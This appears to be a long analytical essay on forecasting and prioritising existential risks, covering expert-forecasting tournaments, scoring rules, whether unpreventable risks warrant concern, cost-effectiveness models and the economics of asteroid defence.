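Critics object that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so the method might forbid everything. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping the pencil seems equally likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This answer works for actions with no plausible way of causing a disaster, but someone still has to judge which actions those are.

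### Estimating without a reliable model

When analysts have no well-tested model, they can ask people for their judgement or build a rougher model from parts they understand. Beard and colleagues rate such methods by how well they use evidence (rigour), how well they deal with uncertainty, and how easily a small research group could apply them:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use |
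|---|---|---|---|
| Extending past data with a simple model | Low | Low | High |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Structured discussion among experts | High to medium | Medium | Low |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium |

These ratings are informal judgements too. No method scores well on everything, and the easiest to use tend to be the least reliable.

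A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. It uses "or" to join alternative causes, such as a late launch and a failed mission, and "and" to join causes that must all occur. A Bayesian network adds the links between causes, so it can represent common-cause failures. But it needs a probability for every link, and when there is little evidence, the answer depends on the analyst's initial assumptions.

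Nearly half the sources in the review relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. Analysts can improve on a simple survey by giving more weight to people who do well on test questions with known answers. In the Delphi technique, a facilitator collects anonymous estimates, circulates them with the reasons for each, and asks everyone to reconsider. This can give participants knowledge they lacked, but it may also push them to agree for the sake of agreement.

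Careful questioning can help when people refuse to give a number. David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and many denied that it could happen. He then asked what fundamental reason ruled it out and what properties such a disease would need. After that, all but one accepted that it was possible.

Prediction markets pay people whose forecasts come true, but this incentive does not work for human extinction because nobody would be alive to collect the money. The forecasting site Metaculus still has a question on extinction and asks users to answer in good faith.

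### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

When Beard and colleagues wrote their review, no superforecasters had estimated the chance of human extinction. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts, usually about events less than two years away. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, nuclear war, disease and other threats, according to Williams, who wrote up part of the results.

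*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October, with prizes for accuracy and for persuading others. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Finally, the organisers merged expert groups with superforecaster groups, and participants debated again and submitted new forecasts.

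The median forecasts appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years:

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

In percentage points, the experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Even for nuclear war, the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction was about seven times the superforecasters' (0.55% against 0.074%), according to figures that a reader quoted under the announcement. People who gave high estimates for one threat also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that the estimates reflected general outlook as well as knowledge of each subject.

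Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They think people may look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of being proved embarrassingly wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

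In comments on the announcement, participants suggested more ordinary reasons for the failure to agree. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten the details of his own argument. Another wanted live calls instead of written comments. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the disagreement may partly be due to how the tournament was run.

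The experts were also not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction. The 6% estimate therefore can't be taken as the view of experts in general.

The form of the question can also change the estimate. When the organisers asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, the estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. Experts and superforecasters have thought more about small probabilities and may be less affected, but even a much weaker effect could be larger than the gap between the two groups' estimates.

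### How accurate the two groups have been

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute compares these outcomes with the forecasts. Experts answering questions in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but neither beat a simple rule of predicting no change or a continuation of current trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

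Both groups underestimated progress in AI. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The four errors are related, since anyone who expected slow progress in general would probably get all four wrong. Both groups also overestimated progress in clean hydrogen and in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

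In November and December 2025, the median expert on the institute's regular AI panel, which began that year, expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. Together, earlier systems had solved three of the problems, but none had solved more than one.

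In April and May 2026 the panel forecast how long a task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR, a group that tests AI systems, reported a result of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. AI had already made nearly all the progress the panel expected over the next eight months.

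Forecasters who underestimate AI's abilities may underestimate both its dangers and how much it will help people respond to dangers. The record so far does not show which group to believe about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-term risk.

### Why one catastrophe cannot settle the matter

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines as the average of (outcome − forecast)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If humanity survives to 2100, the experts' 6% will score 0.0036 and the superforecasters' 1% will score 0.0001. The superforecasters will score better, but both groups considered survival likely.

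Survival would be only weak evidence about which estimate of the risk is right. Suppose a reader thinks extinction risks of 6% and 1% are equally likely to be correct. The chance of survival is 94% under the first estimate and 99% under the second. By Bayes' rule, survival should raise the reader's confidence in the 1% estimate from 50% to 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.94), or 51.3%. Extinction would be stronger evidence for the 6% estimate, but nobody would be left to use it.

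A long list of rare events helps only if the score rewards skill at forecasting them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 events that each have a 50% chance of happening and 50 that each have a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others, and gets a Brier score of 0.125. A second knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the others, and gets about 0.10. The second has the better (lower) score, although the first would be far more useful for preventing disasters.

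Calibration can mislead in a similar way. Forecasters are well calibrated if about 5% of the events to which they give a 5% chance happen. Someone who answered 5% to all 50 rare questions would be well calibrated without being able to tell which events were coming. Testing very small probabilities also takes many cases. By the rule of three, supporting a claimed failure rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 comparable missions without a failure.

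### What forecasters can be scored on

An estimate of a catastrophe's probability often implies how common smaller or earlier events should be. Suppose an analyst expects ten near misses a decade, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, and so puts the risk at about 1% a decade. If there are 30 near misses in the next ten years, the estimate of ten was probably too low by a factor of about three. That count doesn't test the 1 in 1,000 figure, though analysts could score each near miss as nuclear regulators do. Beard and colleagues suggest prediction markets on these smaller or earlier events, such as a large asteroid passing closer than the Moon or a terrorist group setting off a nuclear weapon.

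Forecasts about the steps in a response are easier to score. For an asteroid, forecasters could estimate the odds that NASA will launch NEO Surveyor by a given date, or that Congress will pay for a mission within 18 months of a warning. Their accuracy would be evidence of how well they judge the political part of the problem.

Short-range questions about the same subject are a weaker test, because nobody knows how well skill at answering them carries over to forecasting events decades away. Beard and colleagues report that superforecasters became significantly less accurate when events were more than a year ahead. The next questions from the 2022 tournament, including one on how many international health emergencies have killed at least 10,000 people, will have answers in 2030. They will test forecasts made eight years ahead, still far short of 2100.

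Another approach is to ask what a panel will conclude later, but a forecast of how its members will vote can be mistaken for the probability of each outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's AI panel asked what share of its members would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress by 2030. As *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) points out, the report then presented the answers as the probability of each outcome, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. A member who was sure that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute later corrected the report.

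## Whether unpreventable or very unlikely risks deserve concern now

In February 2013 a meteor exploded over Russia, and a larger asteroid passed close to Earth the same day. A few weeks later, in the radio commentary *Should We Worry About Cosmic Calamity?*, the philosopher Andrew Fiala (2013) advised listeners to worry about other things. He said that a medium-sized rock would probably land in an ocean or a desert, and that if a truly catastrophic one were coming, "there is nothing we could do to stop it", so people might as well hold a doomsday party. He wanted to end malaria before dealing with asteroids.

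Fiala could accept every estimate of the chance of an impact and still give this advice. He claims the chance doesn't matter now, either because nobody can change it or because it is so small.

### The case for not worrying

The argument about unpreventable risks has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Concern about a risk is worth having only if it guides action.
2. No action changes an unpreventable risk.
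3. Concern about an unpreventable risk is therefore not worth having.

A commenter on the forum essay *Our society lacks good self-preservation mechanisms* made the same point, writing that the possibility of everyone dying at any moment is "not much of a cause for alarm" if nobody can do anything about it. The argument is appealing because worry is unpleasant and money spent on a hopeless cause could have bought mosquito nets.

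An ancient version of this idea appears in *The Handbook* (*The Enchiridion*), where the Stoic philosopher Epictetus separates what is within our power, such as our opinions, aims and desires, from what is beyond it, such as our bodies, property and reputation. He warns that people who treat things beyond their power as their own will lament and find fault with gods and men.

By that division, we control whether to attempt a deflection mission but not whether it succeeds, since a rocket can always fail. Epictetus's advice therefore concerns how to feel about the outcome and gives no reason to skip the attempt. It also rests on a belief that many people don't share. The *Broadview Introduction to Philosophy* explains that the Stoics thought the things beyond our power belong to a rationally ordered universe, so accepting them was right as well as prudent.

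The principle that "ought implies can", usually credited to Kant, also supports the argument. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so people who cannot stop an asteroid do no wrong by failing to stop it. But they may still have a duty to find out whether they could, or to store food in case they can't.

### Fear that fits and fear that helps

Concern can mean a feeling, such as fear, or it can mean spending time and money. Philosophers who study emotions disagree about whether a feeling has to be useful.

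In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says that people feel fear only while they have some faint hope of escape, because "fear sets us thinking what can be done" and nobody does that when things are hopeless. His example of people without fear is men who are being flogged and are already nearly dead. Their lack of fear hardly shows that their situation is less fearful, and in the same chapter Aristotle says that evils are worse when we cannot easily help them.

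According to *Fear beyond danger*, fear responds to a lack of safety, which depends on both how dangerous a thing is and whether it is under control. On that account, being unable to stop an asteroid is a reason to fear it more.

In *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, James Fritz distinguishes two standards for judging an emotion. An emotion is fitting if it matches its object, and prudent if it makes the person's life go better. If a billionaire offers you $1,000 not to be amused by a very funny joke, amusement is fitting but imprudent.

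Anxiety can be fitting even when nothing you do can change the result. Suppose surgeons have just finished operating on someone you love. The patient is equally likely to be healthy or irreparably harmed, and you cannot learn which for five minutes. It is fitting to be anxious while you wait.

The philosopher Charlie Kurth sets a stricter condition, that anxiety is fitting only when a person has reason to investigate the threat further and try to reduce exposure to it. Fritz thinks the operation is a counterexample. He adds the case of an onlooker trapped behind an unbreakable barrier while a child plays with a toy that has a 5% chance of blinding the child in one eye. It would be wrong for the onlooker to feel perfectly calm. Fritz also suspects that usefulness, like the billionaire's money, is the wrong kind of reason because it has no bearing on whether the emotion matches its object.

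If he is right, people can have good grounds for a fear that guides no action. But he would agree with much of Fiala's practical advice. So many bad things might happen that nobody could feel all the fitting anxiety and still live well, so he concludes that most of it is imprudent. A person can accept that dread of an unstoppable asteroid would be fitting and still sensibly think about something else.

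Effort doesn't depend on fear. Paytas (2021) defends fearlessness in *Be not afraid* and notes that people can want to avoid a threat without being afraid of it. An engineer can build a survey telescope calmly. Whether the telescope should be funded depends on whether it could change what happens.

### How sure anyone can be that nothing will help

No action changes an unpreventable risk, by definition. But people have to judge which risks are unpreventable, and they can be wrong:

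expected value of effort = P(effort can change the risk) × value of the effort if it can

Someone who is 95% confident that nothing helps should therefore value effort at a twentieth of its full worth. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would be worth $50 billion if the risk can be changed. At 95% confidence that it can't, the programme's expected value is $2.5 billion, which is still more than it costs. The programme stops being worthwhile only above 98% confidence. If it would be worth only $10 billion, its expected value at 95% confidence would be $500 million, which is less than it costs. Near-certainty that nothing will help can be a good reason to stop, but only if it brings the programme's expected value below its cost.

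Such a judgement can become outdated. Fiala doubted in 2013 that anyone could hit an asteroid with a rocket and push it away from Earth, but in 2022 the DART spacecraft changed the path of the asteroid Dimorphos by crashing into it. Still, an asteroid 10 kilometres across would have about 290,000 times the mass of Dimorphos if the two were equally dense. After the same collision, it would take more than 7 million years to drift by one Earth radius, compared with 26 years for Dimorphos. Fiala's doubt about ramming may therefore still be justified for the very largest asteroids.

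A commenter on *Our society lacks good self-preservation mechanisms* objected that there might be nothing to do, and the author replied that a lack of evidence for a remedy is not evidence that none exists. That is too strong, because a thorough search that finds nothing lowers the chance that a remedy exists. But if nobody has searched, the lack of a known remedy is very weak evidence that there isn't one.

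People may also gain an ability they lack today before the hazard arrives. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* observes that before the middle of the twentieth century there was no existential risk that people could do anything about. In 1900 nobody could have deflected an asteroid of any size, but astronomers were already improving the methods for calculating orbits that a deflection mission would later need.

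### Hazards that people can survive

Nobody can stop a hurricane, yet Fiala complains that people keep building cities on coasts where hurricanes strike. His complaint makes sense because people can sometimes prevent most of the damage from a hazard they cannot stop. Similarly, when it is too late to deflect a small asteroid, people may still be able to evacuate the region it would hit.

Food stores could likewise keep some people alive after a much larger impact. In another of Fritz's examples, an investor anxious about a stock market crash cannot prevent one, but can diversify their investments so that a crash does less harm.

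There may be nothing useful people can do about some hazards. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites an estimate that an extinction-level gamma-ray burst, a flash of radiation from deep space, hits Earth about once every billion years. Even if people could neither stop nor survive one, the risk could still affect what they should do about other dangers, much as a person who learns of an incurable illness might change a savings plan.

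### How one extinction risk affects the value of preventing another

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a simple model developed by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

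The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% a century, and nearly a thousand centuries if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose that people can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, with no effect on later risks. They add f × r to the chance of getting through the century. Getting through is worth this century plus the expected future after it, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

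f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving the risk this century is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. A reduction of one percentage point, however, is worth less when the total risk is higher:

| Total extinction risk per century | Expected future | Value of cutting this century's risk by one point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 centuries | 0.05 centuries |
| 2% | 49 centuries | 0.5 centuries |
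| 1% | 99 centuries | 1 century |

Preventing an asteroid impact does less good if something else is likely to kill everyone soon afterwards. A large unpreventable risk of extinction is therefore a reason to spend less on preventing other causes of extinction, at least if the goal is to protect the distant future.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies this to a published estimate for biosecurity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its existing level. In their most favourable case, it would save a year of life for about 13 cents. With a total extinction risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to $50. If the programme reduces the risk for only one century, it rises to $250. Thorstad's figure for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of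 life saved, so including the other risks can make the charities the better choice.

How long protection lasts matters a great deal. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, contrasts a law that the next government might repeal after five years with a shield in space that protects Earth for thousands of years.

The model's result has an important exception if, as some people think, humanity is in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon become very low. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 centuries of human life, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays at 20%. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the value falls to about 0.4 centuries, because humanity will probably not survive to reach the safe period. Thorstad doubts the risk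 will fall so far so soon.

### Catastrophes that leave people poorer

Other catastrophes have the opposite effect if they leave survivors. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, consider a society facing two disasters, each of which would halve its future consumption. If the society faced only one, people would give up as much as 33% of their consumption, now and later, to avert it. If the other were also coming and nobody averted it, they would give up as much as 40% to avert the first, because they would be poorer and whatever they could save would matter more to them.

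These calculations assume that extra consumption becomes much less valuable as people get richer. Martin and Pindyck measure welfare as −(1/C₀ + 1/C₁), where C₀ is consumption now and C₁ is consumption later. Without any disaster both are 1. If averting each disaster costs 35% of consumption in both periods, the results are:

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
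| Avert neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Averting only one catastrophe is the best choice, although each project would pass a cost-benefit test by itself. Once people have paid for one project, they have less left, so a further sacrifice hurts more. A government that judged each project separately would buy too much protection in this case.

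An unpreventable catastrophe can therefore make preventing another one more or less worthwhile, depending largely on whether the unpreventable one would kill the people who stand to benefit or leave them alive and poor. In either case, knowing about it guides action, which meets the condition in the first premise of the no-worry argument.

### "Nothing can be done" and "it will be solved anyway"

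A pessimist who says nothing can be done and an optimist who says others will solve the problem anyway both claim that more effort now would not change the odds.

A simple model shows how far each of them could be right. If p is the chance of success, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Suppose that a certain amount of effort always adds 0.1 to the log-odds. That multiplies the odds by about 1.105, with these results:

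| Chance of success before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 90.9% | 0.86 |
| 99% | 99.1% | 0.09 |

The same work lowers the probability of a catastrophe about 25 times as much when that probability is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. The pessimist and the optimist therefore both have a point, since effort matters less when a catastrophe is nearly certain or very unlikely. But with 8 billion lives at stake, lowering the probability by even a tenth of a percentage point saves 8 million lives on average.

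Effort doesn't always achieve the most when the estimated chance of success is 50%. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a problem is nearly hopeless, with a 1% chance of success, and a 50% chance that it is nearly solved, with a 99% chance of success. The overall chance of success is 50%, but effort adds only about 0.1 percentage points in either case. To estimate what effort would achieve, the analyst has to know why the overall chance is 50%.

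The model is only an assumption, and it fails when effort raises the chance of success in jumps. Half the money for a spacecraft may achieve nothing, while the last tenth may raise the chance of success from near zero to 80%. The model also fails if the chance is low only because nobody has tried a method that would probably work, since a little effort could then add much more than 0.1. If the risk is unpreventable, effort adds nothing to the log-odds.

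The optimist's 99% can also defeat itself if people stop working on the problem when they hear it.

### Whether to wait

Even a preventable risk may not deserve much effort today. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that the asteroid Apophis had a 1 in 5,500 chance of hitting Earth in 2036. Experts expected that further observations would almost certainly rule out the impact, but a group of astronauts wrote an open letter calling for strategies and spacecraft to prevent such collisions. Telescope and radar observations later greatly refined the asteroid's orbit, as Bakersfield College's *Asteroid Impact on Earth* describes, and in 2013 NASA ruled out the 2036 impact.

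By waiting, people avoid paying for a response to a false alarm. But if the hazard is real, they have less time left to stop it. If C is the cost of responding, D is the damage from the hazard and p is the chance that it is real, waiting for an answer is better when

(1 − p) × C > p × D × (the fall in the chance of success caused by the delay)

Suppose that a response costs $5 billion, has an 80% chance of preventing $100 billion of damage if it starts now, and that a year of observations would show for certain whether the hazard is real. The expected total of cost and damage is:

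| | If there is a 10% chance that the hazard is real | If there is a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Respond now | $7 billion | $15 billion |
| Wait, with the chance of success still 80% | $2.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Wait, with the chance of success down to 70% | $3.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Wait, with the chance of success down to 30% | $7.5 billion | $37.5 billion |
| Never respond | $10 billion | $50 billion |

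If the hazard has a 10% chance of being real, waiting is better unless the delay lowers the chance of success by more than 45 percentage points. If the hazard has a 50% chance of being real, that threshold drops to 5 points.

To find the latest safe date to start, an analyst works backwards from the last moment at which a response can succeed. Subtracting the median time needed isn't enough, because half of all responses take longer than that. Suppose the response has to be complete by the start of 2050 and takes a median of 7 years, with a lognormal distribution and σ of 0.5, as in the earlier deflection example:

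| Chance of finishing in time | Years to allow | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | start of 2043 |
| 90% | 13.3 | late 2036 |
| 95% | 15.9 | early 2034 |
| 99% | 22.4 | mid-2027 |

A 99% chance of averting the catastrophe in time requires starting about fifteen years earlier than an even chance does. If the deadline is as uncertain as the time needed, even a 95% chance requires a median of 22 years' warning.

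The deadline for preventing a catastrophe may also come well before the damage. Earth's gravity will sharply bend the path of the asteroid Apophis when it passes in April 2029, and that flyby made an impact in 2036 seem possible. A small push before the flyby would have had a much larger effect than the same push afterwards, so the practical deadline for deflecting the asteroid was 2029.

People's feelings are a poor guide to the latest safe date for starting a response. Aristotle noticed that we don't fear things that are a long way off, such as death. But the latest safe date depends on how long the response takes, and it can pass while the hazard still feels remote. A sensible compromise is often to pay early for the cheap parts of a response, such as observations and designs, and put off the expensive parts until closer to the deadline.

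### Ignoring very small probabilities

Some philosophers think people may treat a sufficiently small probability as zero. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed a limit of 1 in 10,000, which was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. He reasoned that such men don't worry about dying before tomorrow, so nobody needs to worry about anything less likely.

Buffon was trying to solve a puzzle about a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the average prize (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, 1/8 × $8), so the average is infinite, yet nobody would pay a fortune to play. Under Buffon's rule, the game is worth $13 because only the first 13 tosses count; the chance of needing exactly 14 is 1 in 16,384, which is small enough to ignore.

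Nicholas Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) have defended modern versions of the idea. Thorstad mentions their work as one possible reason to reject gambles with a very small chance of preventing an existential catastrophe.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a regulator, also uses a limit. It regards a risk of death of about one in a million a year as broadly acceptable for an individual. That limit is reasonable for a factory with a hundred neighbours, where it means one expected death every 10,000 years. But if one hazard exposed all 8 billion people on Earth to the same risk, it would mean 8,000 expected deaths a year.

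Small risks can also add up. If a government ignores 1,000 independent hazards, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, it is ignoring about a 9.5% chance of at least one disaster.

The same hazard can fall above or below a limit depending on whether an analyst gives its probability per year or over a lifetime. The undergraduates' estimate for asteroids at least 140 metres across was about 0.9 in 10,000 a year, just below Buffon's limit, but 1 in 155 over a lifetime, far above it.

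A defender of limits could apply them to the total risk that a policy affects over its life. That would prevent a government from dismissing a large risk because the risk in each year is small. But the government would still have to decide which hazards belong in the same total, and two reasonable groupings could give opposite answers.

Impacts come at random times, so a kind that occurs every 100 million years on average could still happen this century. Philosophy Now's *Absolute Vulnerability* gives this randomness and the size of the loss as reasons not to dismiss extinction-level impacts as too rare to matter.

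### Big bang, low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He offers the title as a slogan for this principle.

Price notes that an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid sending home a patient with a heart attack, and a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. In both cases, the side whose mistake would do more harm has more to prove. He concludes that people who want to set aside a possible catastrophe need much stronger evidence than people who want to investigate it.

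His main example of failure is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that a launch in freezing weather was too dangerous, but managers overruled them, and the explosion in January 1986 killed all seven crew. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the chance at about 1 in 100. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. If the 1 in 100,000 figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been below one in a million.

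Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with the harms that AI was already causing. He objects that the editors dismissed the doomsday without the expertise or near-certainty needed to do so, though he doesn't claim that it will happen. He also sees no reason why people couldn't work on both problems.

He suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a rough upper limit for an acceptable risk to humanity. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, so even this rate means several accidents a year. It is hard to know what period of time should replace a flight when the risk is to humanity. One in 10 million per year would be a strict limit for human extinction, but one in 10 million per day would add up to about 0.4% a century.

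An obvious objection to the principle is Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic powers to harm a trillion people if you refuse. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if any chance matters when the stakes are high enough, he can get your wallet by making the threat bigger. In the same way, anyone could block any project by describing a large enough disaster.

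Price replies that people should rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, which the mugger lacks. Price also argues that the objection doesn't apply to an AI catastrophe, because the probabilities experts have given for one are nowhere near tiny. Expertise is a useful filter, but the reply about AI leaves the general problem unsolved, because it depends on the odds not being small.

The Pascal's mugging objection is weaker if a low bar applies only to investigating a risk, because the mugger demands the wallet immediately and offers nothing to test. An engineer's warning about a seal might justify a day of tests even at odds of one in a million, although cancelling the whole programme would take much better evidence.

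Estimates of huge stakes also need checking before anyone multiplies them by a probability. Thorstad discusses Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Bostrom assumed that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth over the next billion years. But humanity would have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long only if the risk of extinction averaged less than about 2 in a million per century. If the risk today is nearer 20% per century, achieving this seemingly tiny reduction would require making humanity vastly safer for ten million centuries.

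### The price of protection from asteroids

Fiala described preventing an asteroid impact as immensely expensive and the risk as small. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whose figures Thorstad quotes, estimated that efforts in the 1980s and 1990s to detect dangerous asteroids cost about 14 cents per expected life saved. Malaria nets cost about $5,000 per life saved. The asteroid figure is so low because most of the lives counted are those of people not yet born.

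A calculation that Jason Matheny published in 2007 shows how such figures arise:

1. The chance of an extinction-level impact is about 1 in 100 million a year, or 1 in a million over a century.
2. A $20 billion system for detecting and deflecting asteroids halves that chance, which removes a 1 in 2 million chance of extinction.
3. Without an impact, humanity lasts another 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion, which makes 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life.
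4. The system therefore saves 8 billion years of life on average, at $2.50 each.

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* describes this as one of the first formal cost-benefit estimates for an extinction risk. The result depends heavily on the assumed length of the future. Using Thorstad's simple model instead of 1.6 million safe years gives:

| Assumption about the future | Cost per year of life saved |
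|---|---|
| Humanity lasts 1.6 million years | $2.50 |
| Extinction risk of 0.1% a century | $40 |
| Extinction risk of 1% a century | $400 |
| Extinction risk of 20% a century | $8,000 |

Thorstad's benchmark for the best health charities was about $100 per year of life saved. By that benchmark, Fiala is right to put malaria first if the risk from other causes is 1% a century or more, but not if it is 0.1%. Many governments, however, will spend tens of thousands of dollars to save a year of life, and by that standard the system is worth buying in every row.

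Carl Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on giving great weight to the distant future. By Matheny's numbers, a 1 in 2 million chance of saving 10 billion people is 5,000 lives on average, at $4 million each. US agencies typically value a life at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, so the system would pass their test even if they counted only the people alive at the time of the impact.

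All these figures assume that the system can halve the risk. If very large asteroids are too massive to deflect and the system cuts the risk by only 5%, each life saved costs $40 million and the system fails the same test.

Asteroid surveys have also changed the calculation since 2007. Mark Boslough (2016), an impact physicist, said that people no longer have to worry about extinction-class asteroids 10 kilometres across, because astronomers have been searching the sky for them. A new programme aimed at that size would now achieve much less than Matheny calculated. Astronomers have still not found most of the asteroids closer to 140 metres across. These could devastate a region but not end humanity, so a government deciding on the next survey would have to value it by the regional disasters it might prevent.
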